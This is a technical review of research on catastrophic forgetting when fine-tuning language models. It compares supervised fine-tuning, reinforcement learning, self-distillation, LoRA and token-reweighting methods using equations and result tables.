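SFT has the same loss as RL, but with A fixed at 1 and y taken from the dataset. In RL, the model generates y itself, and A can be negative, which pushes probability away from wrong answers. Many RL recipes also add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Any of these differences could explain why RL causes less forgetting.

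### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models (DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o) wrote the SFT targets, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. RL used the same prompts, with no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

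They trained dozens of models with each method, varying the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and drew each method's Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other run beat on the new task without doing worse on the old ones. As new-task scores rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed along the RL frontier but fell along the SFT frontier. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones. SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off. Because a frontier shows both gain and retention, this comparison is fairer to SFT than one that reports only the model with the best new-task score.

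To explain the gap, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. They settled on the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over inputs from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

This needs no data from the old tasks, so a developer can track it during training.

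Most of the evidence comes from a toy task. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognised clothing. Across roughly 500 runs per method, a quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both RL and SFT. The size of the weight changes explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in internal activations explained a little over half. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

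Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this directly in the toy task by computing, for every image, the correct label distribution closest to the starting network's and using it as the SFT target. Suppose the starting network gives an image of an even digit a probability of 0.4 for the label "4", 0.2 for "2" and 0.4 for the odd labels together. A network that always answers "2" is fully correct, and so is one that answers "4" two thirds of the time and "2" one third. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old is 1.61 nats for the first and 0.51 for the second, because the second keeps the original ratio between the two correct labels. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused less forgetting than RL did. So in this network, maximising conditional log-likelihood caused little forgetting when the targets were close to the network's own output distribution.

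### Why RL stays close to the starting model

The same paper includes a theorem about why RL tends to find nearby solutions. Let q be the model's own output distribution restricted to correct answers and rescaled, and let Z be the probability that the model answers correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, the RL gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

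The right-hand side is Z times the SFT gradient for targets drawn from q, so each step of this kind of RL amounts to SFT on the model's current correct answers. Of all distributions that put all their probability on correct answers, q has the smallest KL(q ‖ p_θ). In the digit example, q gives "4" a probability of two thirds and "2" a probability of one third. Repeatedly restricting the model's distribution to correct answers and fitting the model to the result leads to the fully correct model that minimises KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ₀).

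The proof assumes a finite set of outputs and a family of distributions with a convenient geometry, which neural networks do not generally have. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a real network may therefore not reach the closest solution. The theorem also concerns distance on the new task, and they have no mechanistic explanation for why a larger shift on that task would damage other abilities.

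The gradient formula suggests that learning from wrong answers isn't essential, and an experiment on the chemistry questions supports this. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, one for each combination of on-policy or off-policy data with or without negative examples. RL that ignored wrong answers had about the same trade-off as GRPO, while an off-policy method that lowered the probability of another model's wrong answers had about the same trade-off as SFT.

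### Retaining by Doing

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on more models and tasks. They used instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The new tasks were following formatting instructions (IFEval), answering MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting on the tasks they had not trained on, plus competition mathematics and two safety tests. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, wrote the SFT targets, and only correct answers went into training. The results for the larger two models, in percentage points, were:

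| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop is an improvement. SFT learned more than RL on IFEval but lost more of the model's other abilities in every row. SFT on Countdown also made the models much worse chat assistants. In a test that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, it cut Llama's win rate from 41.6% to 0.0%, while RL left it at 42.0%. The SFT answers for this puzzle contained no written reasoning, so the models may have learned to give short replies to everything, and the lower win rate may be a poor measure of what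 they still knew.

These results conflict with a common intuition about the two orders of KL divergence. SFT minimises the forward KL, which heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to anything in the data, so it should keep the model's probability spread widely. RL with a KL penalty of strength β minimises the reverse KL to an ideal model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

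$$p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At β = 0.05, the setting in these experiments, the ideal model multiplies a correct answer's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, relative to a wrong one's, so it is almost exactly the starting model restricted to correct answers. The reverse KL penalises probability placed where the ideal model has little, so a model can lower it by concentrating on one part of the ideal distribution. On this view, RL should be the method that loses old abilities.

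Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show that whether the intuition holds depends on the shape of the model. The target was a mixture of two bell curves, an "old" one holding 75% of the probability and a "new" one holding 25%. When the model was a single bell curve that started near the old one, it had to stretch or move to cover the new one. By the time it covered 90% of the new curve, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL, the SFT-like objective, and slightly more, 0.70, under reverse KL.

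Chen and colleagues then gave the model two bell curves, one near the old target and one partway to the new target. Training with reverse KL moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost unchanged. Training with forward KL took probability from the first curve to cover the new data, and the overlap with the old target fell by 0.12. They argue that a language model resembles the model with two curves, because it already produces many kinds of output.

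The learning rates weaken this comparison. In the two-curve case, the model learned the target with forward KL at a rate of 0.15 but not at 0.01, the rate used for reverse KL, and the simulation included no other rates. The model also began to forget with reverse KL when the new target was farther from where its second curve started.

### How fresh the model's own data must be

To find out which part of RL protects old abilities, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without the KL penalty, RL had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except Llama on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older RL algorithm that uses the raw reward instead of an advantage, learned less than GRPO but usually forgot about as little. That left on-policy data as the most likely cause of the protection.

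However, the data have to stay on-policy during training. When the starting model answered all the prompts once and was then trained on its correct answers, forgetting was still severe. When the answers were regenerated at the start of each epoch, SFT on two Qwen models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on IFEval and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. Sampling once per epoch is also more efficient than sampling new answers at every step, as RL does. SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself. *Finetuning with Sampling (2026)* proposes using sampling to bring existing off-policy data closer to the model's own outputs, then applying ordinary SFT.

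These experiments give the KL law only moderate support. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. One Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0 after training once on its own MMLU answers, while a Llama model trained with RL on Countdown reached a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing. Some of the scatter may come from the measurement, because Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, and outputs for different tasks may differ in length.

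They also tested whether a lower learning rate would let SFT on the starting model's own answers teach the new task with less forgetting. A rate of 10⁻⁵ caused less forgetting than the default of 10⁻⁴, but the model didn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten epochs instead of two. They tried only these two rates, so the test couldn't rule out a better one in between.

### Rival explanations

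Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, explain RL's advantage differently. They trained a Qwen vision-language model with 7 billion weights on seven visual question-answering tasks, one after another. After SFT, its accuracy on the first task fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, and its score on a general test of college-level problems fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. After RL, the general score rose to 54.2%.

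They attribute this to RL updating the model mostly on examples within its competence. When a question is so hard that every sampled answer is wrong, RL has nothing to reinforce, but SFT still pushes the model towards the target answer. The experiments with RL that ignores wrong answers don't rule this out, because that method also learns nothing from questions the model always fails. A stronger objection is that when Chen's group trained a model once on its own correct answers, it still forgot a lot, even though every example was within its competence.

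Lai and colleagues' evidence for RL is also weaker than it looks from the scores, because they used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. That tenfold difference could account for part of the gap in scores.

Off-policy data also vary in how much they differ from the model's own outputs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning (2026)* proves, in a simplified setting, that RL strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT leaves only the strategies that appear in the demonstrations. On this account, forgetting depends on how well the demonstrations suit the model. When the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 wrote the demonstrations, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen3 model. The SFT version of the smaller Qwen3 model beat the RL models on a test of graduate-level science. But the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned and the smaller Qwen3 model was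 not, so the Gemma model may have had more to lose.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, and many datasets contain only demonstrations. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed a method that turns demonstrations into on-policy training. It relies on the fact that a language model can often solve a problem when it sees a worked example in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The same model therefore acts as both student and teacher. For each prompt x with demonstration c, training goes as follows:

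1. The student sees only x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher sees x and c, with a request to answer in its own way. At each position in the student's answer, it gives its probabilities for the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities at those positions towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step, typically 1% to 5% of the way, towards the student's.

The loss that worked best in practice was

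$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where θ stands for the student's weights and φ for the teacher's. This is the forward KL that SFT uses, although the method's derivation uses the reverse. But the prefix y_{<t} comes from the student instead of the demonstration, and the target is a whole distribution from a model much like the student instead of a single token. The slow update in the last step keeps training stable. With a frozen teacher the student learned less, and when the teacher copied the student at every step, training became unstable.

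The method works only if the teacher is good at the task and still close to the starting model. On tool use, the starting model solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher's outputs were 0.68 nats from the starting model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested self-distillation on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They measured its prior capabilities with the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*, on which it averaged 65.5 before training.

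| New task | Start | SFT, new task | Self-distillation, new task | SFT, prior average | Self-distillation, prior average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical reasoning | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

A model trained on the three tasks in turn kept its earlier skills with self-distillation but lost them with SFT. Self-distillation also worked better for teaching new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters from 2025, the self-distilled model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions about the disasters, compared with 80% for the SFT model.

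Training the student on the teacher's own answers improved on ordinary SFT but did not match the full method on tool use, which suggests that on-policy sampling contributed to the gain. That comparison measured learning but not forgetting. The method also depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, it scored below SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, but 4 points above it with 7 billion weights and 7 points above it with 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and took about four times as long.

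On-policy training can still damage a model. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to five models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. All five did worse on competition mathematics, losing 0.8 to 6.4 points. The smallest improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned on-policy from a larger teacher that saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution. The student's data were on-policy in both cases, so the damage came from the targets. Kaur and colleagues suggest that learning from a teacher that has seen the solution makes the student less likely to doubt and check its work.

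### Retuning SFT for gain and retention

For each method, the self-distillation study reported the model with the best validation score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that this rule makes SFT look worse than it is. In the tool-use comparison described earlier, the SFT model with the best new-task score was trained with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 64. Lowering these to 10⁻⁵ and 16 preserved 9.27 more points on the six prior benchmarks and lowered the tool-use score by 1.03 points, which is one question in a test of 97. The original sweep included these lower settings, but the study didn't select them because it compared models only on the new task.

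Joshi and colleagues instead chose the model with the highest sum of two numbers, its gain on the new task and its change on prior capabilities. They measured both on validation data and, except for tool use, reported results on separate test questions. They applied the rule to both methods, with nine categories of prior capability, on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model:

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | Self-distillation gain | Self-distillation drop elsewhere |
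|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT and self-distillation perform about equally on chemistry and tool use. Choosing the SFT model by its chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points on chemistry but lost another 7.1 elsewhere. Self-distillation also needs a selection rule that accounts for performance elsewhere, since choosing that model by its bar-exam score alone gained only 0.1 points on the exam and lost another 3.1 elsewhere.

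They also reran four of the comparisons between SFT and RL from *Retaining by Doing*. The table gives gain and drop in points:

| Model and new task | SFT, original style | SFT, retuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.34, 33.00 | 12.13, −0.55 | 11.95, 1.22 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.56, 25.92 | 18.16, 1.60 | 21.39, 1.97 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.32, 24.00 | 6.23, 2.72 | 8.65, 0.09 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.25, 20.77 | 24.61, 3.88 | 21.60, 0.26 |

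Retuning SFT removed most of the forgetting in every row. In the first row, where the original study had found its worst loss, SFT now matched RL, although RL's gain varied by about 4 points between repeated runs. RL kept an advantage in two rows, learning more on IFEval with the larger model, and both learning more and forgetting less on MMLU with the smaller one. In the last row, SFT learned more and RL forgot less. The comparison slightly favours SFT because RL was not retuned.

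For the small model, the retuned learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, between the two that Chen's group had tried on self-generated answers. The batch size fell from 128 to 16, so the model took eight times as many steps in the same two epochs, which may be why the lower rate no longer held back learning. For the larger model, the original paper gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, but its released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues reproduced the severe forgetting at the higher rate.

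They also looked for ways to reduce the number of tests and training runs. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of model on each task as testing all nine kinds of ability. To need fewer runs, they devised a search that starts with the smallest batch size and lowers the learning rate if the model has lost more than 2 points of prior capability, or raises it otherwise. The search took four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it found a setting whose combined score was 2.7 points below the best.

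### What the retuned results leave standing

The reply shows that off-policy targets do not necessarily cause severe forgetting. Models trained with ordinary SFT on targets written by other models learned chemistry, tool use and MMLU with small losses elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry and then on tool use, gentler settings in the second stage preserved its chemistry performance about as well as self-distillation did.

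On-policy training still does better on the bar exam. When losses elsewhere were limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. At each method's best combined score, SFT had lowered the model's mathematics score by about 19 points and self-distillation by about 2, though both had lowered instruction following by about 23 points. In a 14-billion-parameter model, self-distillation still had the advantage, gaining about 5 points more on the exam and losing about 2 points fewer elsewhere.

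Self-distillation was also less sensitive to its settings. Its forgetting went from mild to severe over a wider range of learning rates, and beyond that range it usually forgot less than SFT. A developer who can't test many settings might prefer it for that reason, even though it requires generating answers and, according to Joshi and colleagues, training costs about 1.9 times as much as with SFT.

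*RL's Razor* is harder to dismiss because its frontiers already accounted for retention. Its sweep also included the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batch size of 16 that worked well in the retuned tool-use run, and SFT still did worse than RL. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that study, which used a model with 3 billion weights instead of 7 billion and tried no SFT learning rate below 10⁻⁵. Lin's group trained a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size on medical calculations and saw heavy forgetting at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and far less at 10⁻⁶. Lower rates might therefore narrow the gap in *RL's Razor*, but nobody has yet shown whether they do.

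*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) isolates the effect of the text's source more cleanly, by varying it separately from the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to match the token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, using answers written by either the student or the teacher. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the answers. In a finer sweep of learning rates on the arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's answers (off-policy) forgot slightly less at nearly every rate.

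With the forward KL, the student reached 71% to 73% on the new tasks at either learning rate, so the lower rate avoided most of the forgetting with almost no loss in performance on those tasks. On-policy answers did help the student solve harder versions of the arithmetic puzzles. However, the teacher came from the same model family as the student and supplied a full distribution at each position, whereas ordinary SFT supplies a single token. Piskorz and colleagues give good evidence that training on a model's own text does not by itself prevent forgetting, but they did not test targets in a style far from the model's own, where the case against off-policy data is strongest.

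## Comparisons with restricted updates and altered losses

Ordinary SFT updates all of a model's parameters and weights every target token equally in the loss. Many proposed remedies for forgetting change one of these choices while keeping the same target outputs. These methods are easy to overrate, because anything that makes training gentler looks good compared with plain SFT at too high a learning rate. Lowering the learning rate is easy, so a new method has to beat plain SFT at a rate that works well for both learning the new task and preserving prior capabilities.

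### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on difficult material. They trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on code or mathematics, using either questions with answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for mathematics) or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. To measure retention, they averaged accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The main results, in percent, were:

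| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

The new-task scores are each method's best, while most of the retention scores come from late in training. The LoRA scores are for rank 256, except the 50.9 in the first row, which is for rank 64.

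Random guessing would score about 33% on the three retention tests. After training on code questions, the fully fine-tuned model scored only 8 points above chance, and the rank-64 LoRA model scored 18 points above. But the rank-64 model also learned less, scoring 41.7% on the coding test after four epochs. Rank-256 LoRA is a fairer comparison because it matched full fine-tuning on code, and it still forgot less. LoRA had no such advantage in mathematics. Full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting on the question data, and on raw text it learned much more with about the same retention.

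Biderman and colleagues also tried two standard ways to limit overfitting, weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). On the code questions, neither reduced forgetting.

Biderman and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and found that LoRA's best rates were about ten times higher than those for full fine-tuning. They did this to give LoRA the best chance of matching full fine-tuning on the new task. If they didn't consider retention when choosing the rates, the fully fine-tuned model might have kept more of its general ability after training on code at a lower rate.

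Learning rates matter just as much when comparing versions of LoRA. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 language and image tasks. Performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and plain LoRA with good settings matched or beat most of the variants. The experiments measured performance on the new tasks rather than forgetting, but they show how easily a method can appear to be an improvement when the baseline is untuned.

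### What a low rank restricts

LoRA computes with W₀ + BA, where B starts at zero and A is random. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. A plain gradient step in full fine-tuning changes the matrix by −ηG. At LoRA's first step, the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero, so only B changes. Leaving out LoRA's scaling factor, the change in the layer's weights is

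$$\Delta W = -\eta\,G A^\top A$$

For an input vector h, the layer's output therefore changes by −ηGAᵀAh, which is zero when Ah is zero. With rank 64 and 4,096-dimensional inputs, Ah is zero for every h in a 4,032-dimensional subspace. But A is random, so this subspace has no particular connection to the inputs that matter for old tasks.

Restricting the update can reduce forgetting or increase it, depending on which directions remain. In the two-weight model, full fine-tuning moved the weights from (1, 0) to (1.6, 0.8), which changed the old prediction from 1 to 1.6. If training could move the weights only along (0, 1), it would fit the new example at (1, 1.25) and leave the old prediction at 1. If it could move them only along (1, 0), it would fit the new example at about (2.67, 0) and raise the old prediction to about 2.67.

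Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for this kind of difference in trained models. Their tool was the singular value decomposition, which writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple terms:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term multiplies the input's component along the direction v_i by σ_i, then adds that multiple of the direction u_i to the output. For inputs of a given size, the terms with the largest σ_i have the greatest effect on the output.

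After LoRA training, some of the strongest terms had directions unlike any in the starting model. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. A direction is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every direction in the starting matrix is below a chosen threshold. This is possible even though the starting directions span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the starting directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 to each.

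Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders among the ten strongest terms of a matrix. LoRA produced them at ranks up to 256 in Llama 2 and up to 16 in RoBERTa, a smaller language model. There were none in a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics using LoRA at rank 2,048, where the update is closer to that of full fine-tuning.

On six classification tasks, LoRA and full fine-tuning brought RoBERTa to equal accuracy, but LoRA raised the loss on old text less. Since accuracy was equal, LoRA's advantage there can't come simply from learning less. Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained rank-8 LoRA on one of these tasks at several learning rates. Higher rates produced both more intruders and more forgetting, and at the highest rates LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Two common choices of α, a constant that scales LoRA's update, gave the same accuracy on the new task but very different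 amounts of forgetting.

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether intruders cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest intruder term in each matrix after training. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these terms to 30% of their size cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking original terms of similar strength made forgetting worse. These results are much better evidence that intruders cause forgetting than the correlation between the two, which was 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2.

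Intruder dimensions also accumulate. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next, LoRA lost earlier skills faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. The study varied the learning rate for LoRA but not for the full fine-tuning baseline, so it shows that LoRA can forget a lot with poor settings, but not which method forgets less when both have their best settings.

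### Protecting chosen directions

A trainer can also keep the full-rank update and block only the directions that matter for old tasks. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the input directions to protect. The constrained update is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

The second factor gives zero for any protected direction v, so the layer's response to v doesn't change. In the two-weight model, the old input is (1, 0) and the gradient on the new example points along (0.6, 0.8). Removing the protected part leaves (0, 0.8), and training ends at (1, 1.25) with no forgetting. This projection prevents any movement in important directions, while EWC only penalizes it.

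With Adam, the projection has to come after the rescaling. If the old input were (0.6, 0.8), an update along (0.8, −0.6) would leave the old prediction unchanged. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, so rescaling after the projection would turn this direction into (1, −1) and change the old prediction.

In a language model, the hard part is choosing V, the directions to protect. One option is to run old text through the model and record the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most, which requires suitable text. Another is to protect the strongest singular directions of the starting weights, which requires no data. But a large singular value shows only that the layer amplifies a direction, and old tasks may also depend on weaker ones.

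The LoRA experiments give a reason to doubt the data-free choice. Shuttleworth and colleagues analysed the Llama 2 models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. Full fine-tuning had left the strongest singular directions roughly in place, yet on code it caused far more forgetting than LoRA. Preserving these directions approximately is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting. Preserving them exactly might work better, but it could also block changes that the new task needs.

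### Why improbable tokens dominate the gradient

The other group of remedies still trains all the weights but changes how much each target token counts in the loss, because improbable targets produce the largest gradients. If the model gives the target a probability of p, the gradient with respect to the target's logit has magnitude 1 − p.

A target can be improbable because the model strongly favors another word or because it spreads probability over many words. In the example of the room, suppose the model gives "huge" a probability of 0.98 and "enormous" and "vast" 0.01 each, and the target is "vast". In another context, suppose it gives 100 words 0.01 each, including the target. The push on the target is 0.99 in both cases, but the whole gradient is about 40% longer in the first, because nearly all the downward push falls on "huge".

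The difference over a whole run is larger. Where 100 words are equally likely, any small rise in the target's logit makes it the model's first choice. For "vast" to overtake "huge", its logit has to rise by log(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6, relative to that of "huge". The updates move the weights in much the same direction until that gap closes, so training against a confident prediction probably changes the weights much more than training on an uncertain one.

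### Masking improbable tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, started from the observation that models forget less when they train on their own answers. They suspected that the benefit came from the answers' high probability rather than from who wrote them. On a set of Python exercises, human-written solutions had an average perplexity of 4.83 for Llama 3, compared with 1.16 for the model's own correct solutions.

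Selective token masking keeps the human-written solutions but removes improbable tokens from the loss. Before training, the starting model computes token probabilities in one pass over each solution, and any token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4) gets a loss weight of zero. These tokens still serve as context for later ones. The method excluded between 20% and 24% of the tokens from the loss.

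Most of the experiments used LoRA. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama 3, trained on the Python exercises at two learning rates. Changes are percentages of the starting model's scores, and the last column is the average across tests of mathematics, science and database queries.

| Method | Learning rate | Change on Python | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
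| Plain SFT | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Plain SFT | 10⁻⁷ | +1.3% | −1.6% |
| Masking | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | +3.2% | +0.2% |
| Masking | 10⁻⁷ | +2.2% | +1.4% |

At the usual learning rate, masking seems to prevent the model from collapsing. At a much lower rate, plain SFT avoids almost all of the damage, and masking is only a few percent better on both measures. Wu and colleagues emphasise that masking works across a wide range of rates, which is convenient. They measured forgetting under plain SFT at only two of the six rates they tried, so plain SFT might have done even better at a rate in between.

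Plain SFT on the exercises lowered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2's scores on other tasks by 38.2%. Masking a random quarter of the tokens reduced the loss to 8.6%, masking the most probable quarter reduced it to 7.9%, and masking improbable tokens eliminated it. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on which tokens were masked, which suggests that the plain SFT baseline was fragile.

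Masking also changed the weights much less than plain SFT did. In Llama 3, the size of the LoRA update fell from 17.75 to 0.55. Wu and colleagues used weight decay and dropout to keep plain SFT's updates to roughly that size, but the models still lost 3.5% to 11.2% on other tasks. Smaller updates therefore explain only part of the benefit.

The paper tests full fine-tuning only once, on Gemma 2 at a single learning rate. Plain SFT lowered scores on other tasks by 31.9%, while masking lowered them by only 0.1%. But both models also got worse at Python exercises, the task they were trained on, scoring 8.8% lower with masking and 28.0% lower with plain SFT than before training. This makes the setting a poor baseline for judging any remedy.

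### Confident conflicts

Masking by probability discards improbable target tokens whether the model is uncertain or confidently favours another token, so it also removes those from which an uncertain model has most to learn. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, try to separate these cases using the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model favours one token and high when it spreads probability widely. They call a target a confident conflict if both its probability and the entropy are low.

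They found many such tokens in text from people or other models and few in text sampled from the model itself. These tokens were often names, rare terms or errors in the data. In a pilot experiment, they masked every token in the lowest 15% on both measures, and almost all the forgetting on their benchmarks disappeared.

Their full method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), uses a gradual weight. It multiplies each token's loss by

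$$\tilde H_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}$$

where H_t is the entropy over the model's 20 most probable tokens. The weight is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if it finds all 20 equally likely. The table compares it with masking and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), an earlier method that multiplies the loss by the target's probability.

| Model's prediction | Target's probability | Masking | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
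| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; target is the first | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1; target is the last | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01; target is the last | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 20 equally likely tokens | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

All three methods give almost no weight to the confident conflict in the third row. Only EAFT keeps the full loss in the last row, where the model has no strong prediction to overwrite. EAFT also gives low weight to tokens the model already predicts with confidence, but their gradients are small anyway.

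Diao and colleagues trained models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their general score averages tests of academic knowledge, instruction following and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to.

| Model and new task | New task: before, SFT, EAFT | General: before, SFT, EAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 68.3, 69.4, 69.3 | 81.1, 76.5, 80.1 |
| GLM4 9B, mathematics | 34.5, 40.1, 39.4 | 76.6, 70.6, 72.7 |
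| Qwen2.5 32B, mathematics | 43.8, 66.5, 65.5 | 84.8, 81.6, 83.7 |
| Qwen3 4B (reasoning version), medicine | 72.6, 73.6, 73.7 | 86.1, 81.3, 84.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, tool use | 60.5, 61.4, 60.8 | 81.1, 74.8, 77.5 |

EAFT kept more general ability than plain SFT in every row and learned nearly as much. The row for the 32-billion-weight model is the most persuasive, since that model had a lot of room to improve. The three Qwen3 models gained about a point or less from either method, so there was little benefit to weigh against the forgetting. In the first row, over three quarters of SFT's loss of general ability came from the Chinese pronoun test.

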